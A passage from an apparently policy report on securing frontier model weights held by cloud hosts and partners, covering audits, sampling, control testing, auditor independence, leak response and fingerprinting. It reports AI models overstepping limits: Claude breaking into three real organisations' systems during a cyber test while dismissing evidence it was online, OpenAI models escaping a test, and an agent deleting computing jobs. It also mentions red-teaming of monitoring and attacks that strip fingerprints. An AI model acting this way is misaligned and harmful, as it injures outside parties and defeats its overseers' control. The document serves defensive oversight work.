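Article 30 also lets the two sides agree on another way to provide assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, which is the host's best objection to being inspected. For example, instead of inspecting a shared control room directly, the inspector might rely on a report by someone both sides trust.

A supplementary EU regulation lets financial firms use pooled audits, in which several customers of the same supplier send one team and share the results. They can also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but must not rely on those alone over time. They must check that the documents cover the important systems, and must keep the right to carry out their own audits.

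The EU's financial supervisors can also inspect the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies for this oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some companies that host frontier weights therefore already have to accept inspections, though the purpose of these inspections is to protect the financial system.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives audit rights to financial firms but not to AI developers. A developer could still copy the wording into its contract with a cloud host, and could propose a pooled audit with other developers that use the same host. If three developers split a $1 million audit equally, each pays about $333,000 and the host manages one visit instead of three.

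The developers are competitors, however, and none would want a rival to learn where its weights are or how it protects them. Brundage and colleagues describe a method from company takeovers that would help, in which a "clean team" sees the confidential material but takes no part in business decisions that could benefit from it. Each developer would get the findings on shared guards, doors and staff, plus a private annex on its own machines. The team would also have to test against the strictest developer's terms, because otherwise the audit would only show whether the holder met the others' lower standards.

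DORA is less useful as a template when a bank itself holds the weights, because it gives the bank rights over its supplier, and here the developer, as supplier, needs to inspect the bank. The developer has to negotiate that right separately, and the bank's regulator may have rules about who can enter the bank's data centre.

### How many sites to inspect

An inspector can't visit every building, so a clean result depends partly on luck. Suppose a host keeps readable weights at 60 sites, 3 of them break the contract's terms, and the developer inspects 10 at random. The chance that all 3 bad sites are among the 50 that nobody visits is:

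**(50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58) = 57%**

The developer is therefore more likely than not to see 10 compliant sites and conclude that every site complies. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad site, it would need to inspect 38. These figures assume that inspectors notice every visible breach. If they miss half, the chance of finding nothing in 10 visits rises to 77%.

A clean result should therefore change the developer's estimate only a little. If the developer started with a 20% chance that the host had 3 bad sites and an 80% chance that it had none, 10 clean visits would lower the 20% to about 13%. This matters more for weights than for most things companies audit. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a set of invoices, but each of the 3 bad sites would have a full copy of the model.

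The developer can do better by choosing sites according to risk. Suppose it identifies 15 sites where violations seem more likely, perhaps because the site is new, the host leases the building, or the machines don't support attestation. The table shows the chance of finding no violations under three plans.

| Bad sites among the 15 risky ones | 10 sites at random | 10 of the risky sites | 8 risky sites and 2 others |
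|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 57% | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 57% | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 57% | 33% | 43% |
| None | 57% | 100% | 87% |

If the developer sends all 10 inspections to the sites it considers risky, it is almost guaranteed to find a problem if it judges risk well, but will find nothing if it judges badly. A host that works out the rule can also keep its bad practices at the other 45 sites. The mixed plan gives up some chance of detection so that any site might be inspected.

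Inspecting over several years also helps. If the same sites remain noncompliant and the developer visits 10 sites it hasn't yet inspected at random each year, the chance of having found none of them falls to 29% after two years and 12% after three. But a site manager who knows that no site gets a second visit can let security slip after the first, so a few repeat visits are worthwhile. Short notice is useful too, because a month's warning gives the host time to make a site look compliant.

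Sampling can also miss violations in records. If 20 of 1,000 access approvals are improper, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 60% chance of finding none of the improper ones. A computer can check all 1,000, so the developer should ask for the complete file and reserve human inspectors for what a computer can't check.

### Testing that a control runs

A control can be documented and work in most places, yet still be off where it is needed. Anthropic disclosed an example in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company uses blocking classifiers, programs that check a conversation and stop the model from helping someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

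According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated people it worries about. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

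Afterwards, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the stored conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose task was to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also concluded that there are more likely to be other failures of this kind that it doesn't know about than it had previously thought.

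The contractors had access to a model and not to its weights, so this wasn't a failure of weight security. But a holder's block on outbound data could fail in the same way, for example if an engineer exempted one group of machines during a repair and the exemption also silenced the alarms. Most kinds of audit evidence would have missed Anthropic's gap:

- On a questionnaire, Anthropic could honestly have answered that it ran the classifiers.
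- An auditor who tried a forbidden request on the public product would have seen the classifier block it.
- An auditor who read the flags from the feedback platforms would have found none, which looks the same as good behaviour.
- Anthropic's own list of places to check wouldn't have helped, because its February report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic was paying some of these contractors to provoke harmful answers, so working classifiers should probably have flagged hundreds of conversations. An auditor who compared the expected number of flags with the empty log would have had good reason to investigate.

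The auditor can test a control more directly by triggering it on purpose. It can create a decoy file of random numbers, about as large as the model, and try to copy it out of the protected network. The holder passes if the system blocks the transfer, someone receives an alert within the agreed time, and the attempt appears in the log that the developer sees. The auditor should repeat this test from every kind of account and every group of machines, starting with those that have exemptions. It also needs to build its own list of machines from purchase records, network maps and key requests, since the holder may have forgotten some.

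How often these tests run matters as much as how thorough they are. If an automatic test tries every route once a week, a broken control goes undetected for a week at most. With one audit a year, it goes undetected for six months on average, even if the auditor never misses anything.

Attacking a control can also reveal weaknesses that its owner hasn't found. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. thezvi adds that none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, which is only partly reassuring because it means Anthropic had been running the system with worse ones.

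### Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies

By the end of 2025, a few outside organisations were testing frontier models, mostly with the same access as ordinary customers and for a few weeks at a time. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from several of those organisations, proposed audits much closer to financial ones. The auditor would see confidential information, check the company's claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They want these audits to cover the theft of weights, among other risks.

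They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of direct tests, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in places it didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
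| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if investment started soon. By their definitions, finding the classifier gap would have required at least an AAL-2 audit, and the auditor would also have had to choose to look at the feedback platforms.

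The proposal is designed for developers, but it is also directly relevant to third-party holders. Brundage and colleagues warn against "portfolio blindness", which means auditing a company's best-behaved system and missing a riskier one elsewhere. One of their examples is a customised model whose weights the developer has moved to a customer's data centre. The audits that Illinois will require, and those promised under the White House accord, could miss such a model if they cover only the developer's own network.

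A contract could usefully require the auditor to assume the worst about anything the holder refuses to show without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. A holder that wouldn't open one building would then get an adverse finding for that building, so it couldn't avoid a bad result by refusing access.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. Later that month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first such evaluator. In October, it gave similar access to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people involved have company equipment and desks.

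These evaluators could see far more than a visiting auditor, but little of it is likely to concern other companies' data centres. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. The evaluators could still usefully read the hosting contracts and check whether Anthropic has ever used its audit rights.

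Auditors would also need the right skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team it examines. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes him as saying that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. At a data centre, auditors would need to interview guards, technicians and whoever approves emergency access, and specialists in model behaviour may not know what to ask them.

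### Who pays, and who can stop publication

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put more than half of the firm's income from Enron at risk.

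Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a similar weakness, because Anthropic pays for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better, and says it is paying because neither exists yet. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires that independent evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by the fees.

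Audits of a holder can involve two conflicts of interest. The holder pays for its own SOC 2 report and wants a clean one. A developer that sends its own inspectors may not want to find problems either, because it has told the public that its weights are secure and can't quickly move a model out of data centres it has booked for ten years. A regulator or investor shouldn't assume that an auditor hired by the developer is looking hard for problems.

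Developers and holders could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

A company's control over publication can affect a reviewer's independence as much as money can. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's report, which let them look for weak arguments but gave them little chance of finding a system that the company forgot to mention.

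Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes the two companies citing confidential information as they negotiated for a say over what outside auditors publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under their newer arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details, though Amodei has said it couldn't do so just because a finding was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor quoted by Krywko, expects commercial and political interests to influence redactions anyway, and fears that auditors who share an office with staff will come to identify with them.

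Some redaction is unavoidable in a report on weight security, but the auditor can limit the harm by stating whether the missing material affected its conclusions, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does. Reviewers have also published unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

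### A checklist for judging an audit report

These questions apply to any report on a holder, whether it comes from an accountant, a penetration tester or the developer's own inspector.

1. **Which buildings, machines and suppliers did the auditor examine?** Compare them with the developer's registry of copies. Treat any copy outside the scope as unaudited.
2. **Which dates does the report cover?** Ask what has changed since the last one, especially sites, suppliers and software.
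3. **Which attackers did the auditor have in mind?** If the report names none, it can't support a claim that the holder meets SL3 or the developer's own tier.
4. **Who chose the sites and records?** A sample picked by the holder shows the holder at its best. Work out how likely the sample was to miss a few bad sites.
5. **How much notice did the holder get?**
6. **What did the auditor test, and what did it take on trust?** "Management confirmed" means that nobody checked.
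7. **Did anyone try to set off each control?** Look for tests from exempted accounts and machines, and for proof that the attempts reached the log.
8. **What did the holder refuse to show?** A refusal should count against it.
9. **Did the auditor return to check the repairs?** A promise to fix a fault by June is still an open fault in May.
10. **Who paid, and what else does the auditor sell to either company?**
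11. **Who could veto or redact the report?** The auditor should state whether anything missing would change its conclusions.

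## Responding when a holder breaches the terms or leaks weights

Audits can miss a holder that is breaking its contract, so a developer also needs a plan in case a holder loses control of the weights. A fast response matters most at the start, while someone may still be copying them. Once the weights are public, the developer may be able to find out whose copy leaked and claim compensation, but it can't get the weights back.

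### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful model of its kind that the public could then download.

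Meta didn't deny the leak, and it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta has not said who leaked the weights, though it was probably someone with approved access. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta soon filed takedown requests, but 4chan users said they were already running the model on their own machines.

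The Mistral leak took a similar route. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found it scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark and guessed it was Mistral's. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch apparently didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it, and commented that the poster "might consider attribution".

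In both cases, the developer could have prevented the leak by not sharing the weights. Most of the researchers and early customers could probably have done their work through an API or on the developer's own machines. For those who needed a copy, a contract could have limited how many people could access it and banned storage on personal devices.

Documented leaks of closed weights through a partner are hard to find after Miqu. In the closest later theft, which also involved Mistral, hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data in May 2026 through a contaminated software kit, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, which needs only a model's answers, not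 its weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Two partner failures in 2026

Two other failures at Anthropic's partners involved access to models rather than weights, but they are rare evidence of how long such problems last and who finds them.

In the first, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

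The ninety-minute response made up less than 0.5% of the two-week exposure, so an instant response would barely have shortened it. A contract duty to report suspected access within 24 hours might not have helped either, since the warning came from an outsider. It would have been more useful to require that each key work only from approved machines and only for the models a contractor needs, and that vendors share their access logs with Anthropic every day.

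The same month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026) adds that those details concerned Anthropic's past practices, which let the group guess the model's location. It is unclear whether this is the incident that Anthropic later described. If the reports are right, data leaked from one vendor helped the group use a login from another, so contracts should also treat model names and locations as confidential.

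The other failure happened at Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for Anthropic. Anthropic told Claude that the test environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude then broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

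Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything either.

Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test runs also missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it that August while collecting records for METR. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

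The most useful contract term here would have named the company responsible for isolating the test environment from the public internet and required it to check that isolation before each run. Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to run this kind of check. Requiring a review of network logs would have been a good second defence, because traffic to the public internet should have stood out in a test that was supposed to have none.

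Such a mistake can also affect more than one developer. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved the same testing company. A developer that learns of a fault at a shared partner should therefore consider warning its competitors.

### The first hours

The holder should tell the developer as soon as it suspects that someone has copied the weights. Each side needs a contact who answers at any hour and has the authority to cut a connection. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the Thursday it found the first signs of trouble, but didn't notify Irregular or the victims until Monday. Stopping the tests limited the harm from that delay. But a thief still copying weights at 10 megabytes a second could take about 3.5 terabytes in four days.

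The holder should first block outbound traffic to stop further copying, then save the machine's memory as evidence, and only then shut the machine down. Shutting it down sooner would erase whatever the thief's program left in memory. The holder also needs to keep network records, key requests, door logs and camera recordings, which systems often delete automatically.

An image of a server that was running the model can contain readable weights. A forensic firm that takes the image away therefore becomes another holder, so it should either accept the same security terms or examine the image on site. If the weights were in a trusted execution environment, the image contains only encrypted memory, which protects the weights but may also hide what the thief did.

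A holder with gaps in its logs may never be able to show whether a copy of the weights left its systems. ai.rud.is describes a similar logging gap at Anthropic, where an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody was logging AI use by the employee involved.

The developer revokes the holder's keys and stops issuing new ones. This worked well in April because the contractors had only access, not a copy of the weights, and their access ended when Anthropic closed the route. Revocation is less effective after weights are stolen, because it doesn't affect a copy the thief can already read and may not immediately stop a machine that is already running.

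If the thief took only an encrypted file, the developer should destroy every copy of the key that opens it. Re-encrypting the holder's remaining files with a new key isn't enough, because the old key would still open the stolen file. The developer also needs to replace any passwords or keys that the affected holder shares with other holders.

### Suspending a holder

Not every breach justifies cutting a holder off. The contract can set out the response in advance, so that the two companies don't have to negotiate it during an emergency. One possible scale is:

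| Breach | Immediate response | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Missed security fix or late report | Written deadline; no new models until the holder meets it | Proof of the repair |
| Weights at an unapproved site | No more keys for that site | An inspection and a list of wiped devices |
| Suspected copying | Block outbound traffic; revoke keys on the affected machines | A forensic report that the developer accepts |
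| Confirmed leak | Revoke all the holder's keys; warn other holders | New terms and an outside assessment, if the developer still wants the partnership |

Suspicion should be enough to justify a short suspension, even if most alarms are false. Suppose a suspension costs $2 million in lost service and stops half of real thefts, each of which would cost the developer $5 billion. Suspending is worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 1 in 1,250 ($2 million ÷ $2.5 billion). These figures are invented, but a theft would cost so much more than a suspension that more cautious figures would probably also favor suspending.

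The holder bears much of the cost of a false alarm, so it may stop reporting weak suspicions if each report shuts down its service. The developer could agree to compensate the holder for suspensions that turn out to be unnecessary, provided the holder reported promptly. The developer also needs spare capacity elsewhere, since it can't easily suspend a host that serves most of its customers.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. By the end of August, it had resumed them under its new practices for testers. Pausing tests for a few weeks is manageable, but pausing a product that hospitals or banks use every day for that long would be much harder.

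### Tracing the leak with fingerprints

A developer can give each holder a slightly different version of the model so that a leaked copy reveals which holder it came from. It can make tiny changes to the weights, or train each version to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. Checking for changes in the weights requires the leaked file, but the secret questions also work on a stolen model offered through an API.

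Telling *n* holders apart takes at least log₂(*n*) bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible labels. Six bits are enough to label 64 holders. A developer would need 10 bits to give each of 1,000 groups of machines a separate label.

In practice, the labels have to be much longer, for three reasons:

- **Damage.** Compression or fine-tuning can change some of the bits. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, all six survive only 53% of the time. Repeating each bit nine times and taking the majority raises this to 99.5%, but uses 54 bits.
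- **False accusations.** If 64 holders use all 64 six-bit labels, a damaged label always points to an innocent holder. With random 40-bit labels, an unrelated pattern has only about a 1 in 17 billion chance of matching any of the 64.
- **Collusion.** Two holders can compare their copies, find the differences and mix them. If their labels are 000101 and 000110, they can produce 000111, which may belong to someone else.

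In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos devised labels that can identify at least one member of a colluding group, with a small chance of error. Their length grows with the square of the number of colluders, so protecting against ten colluders takes about 25 times as many bits as protecting against two.

A large model can hold labels of this length. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues trained 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model performed about as well as before, and many of the pairs remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

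It is harder for a fingerprint to survive a deliberate attack. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested attacks that someone serving a stolen model could use to hide its origin. The attacks defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting methods they tested, while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to catch a careless employee, like the one who leaked Miqu, than a skilled thief who expects them. The Miqu case is only limited evidence that they catch careless leakers, because Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the customer.

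A match between the label in leaked weights and the label in a holder's copy shows whose copy leaked, but not who took it or whether the holder was at fault, since a hacker may have stolen it. The holder could also argue that the leak came from the developer, which has every version. To counter that argument, the developer can mark its own working copy differently, give an independent party the list of labels before delivery, and keep records of who could open each version.

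Fingerprints also add work. Each version is a different file, so a key service has to approve each one separately, and the developer has to check that the changes haven't affected the model's behaviour or safeguards.

### What legal action can achieve

The quickest legal tool is a copyright takedown notice, which asks a website to remove a file. Meta sent one to GitHub on 20 March 2023, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories (Meta, 2023). If a user files a counter notice, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues (GitHub, *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*). Some users argued that copyright doesn't cover weights because they are the output of a mathematical process, not a person's creative expression. A takedown notice also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

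Trade-secret law fits closed weights better. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a company to stop using a stolen secret and to compensate the owner for its loss. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. An early court order may stop a leak from spreading if the developer knows who has the weights and the court has jurisdiction over them.

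Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, because the program had already spread widely online. A court would probably treat weights shared on BitTorrent the same way. The developer could still sue the person who leaked them, but a judge can't make thousands of unknown people in other countries delete their copies.

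The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the secret. A developer therefore has a stronger case in court if it set strict terms for holders and can prove that it enforced them. If it knew a licensee was ignoring its security duties and did nothing, the defendant can argue that the developer's measures were not reasonable.

Damages rarely cover the developer's loss, because of liability caps and small holders' limited assets. Suing a large host is also awkward, because the developer may depend on it for most of its computing power. An independent arbitrator and a payment fixed in advance would let the developer claim compensation without ending the relationship.

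The threat of legal action deters people and companies with something to lose. An established company is unlikely to build a product openly on stolen weights if a court could shut it down. An employee tempted to copy a file out of enthusiasm may decide against it if the developer can trace the copy. But a civil suit is little threat to a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal group that nobody can identify.

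Losing access to future models may deter a holder more than damages would, if the holder wants to keep doing business with the developer. The developer can withhold its next model without proving its loss in court, provided the contract allows it. The threat works best on licensees and serving partners, whose customers expect the newest model, and less well on a host that also serves other developers.

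### Reporting to regulators and the public

The developer has to report a theft without waiting to trace the leak or sue, because some legal deadlines start when it learns of the theft. It should tell the other holders before it tells the public, so that they can fix any security flaw they share with the holder that leaked the weights. If the stolen model is good at hacking or biology, the developer should also give early warning to the security agencies and companies that may have to defend against it.

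The first public account should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it thinks. On 30 July, Anthropic described its test incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. After a longer investigation, it said that Claude had dismissed considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the company should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. A developer investigating a leak of weights could give an outside investigator similar access, since it may be reluctant to find that its own mistake contributed.

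After a leak, outsiders will probably ask a developer the kind of questions Meta faced over LLaMA. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave Meta nine days to say how many researchers had received the weights, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent a leak and how it was tracking the copies (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or on its own machines. A developer that keeps a registry of its holders and records why each one needed a copy could answer most of those questions the same day.
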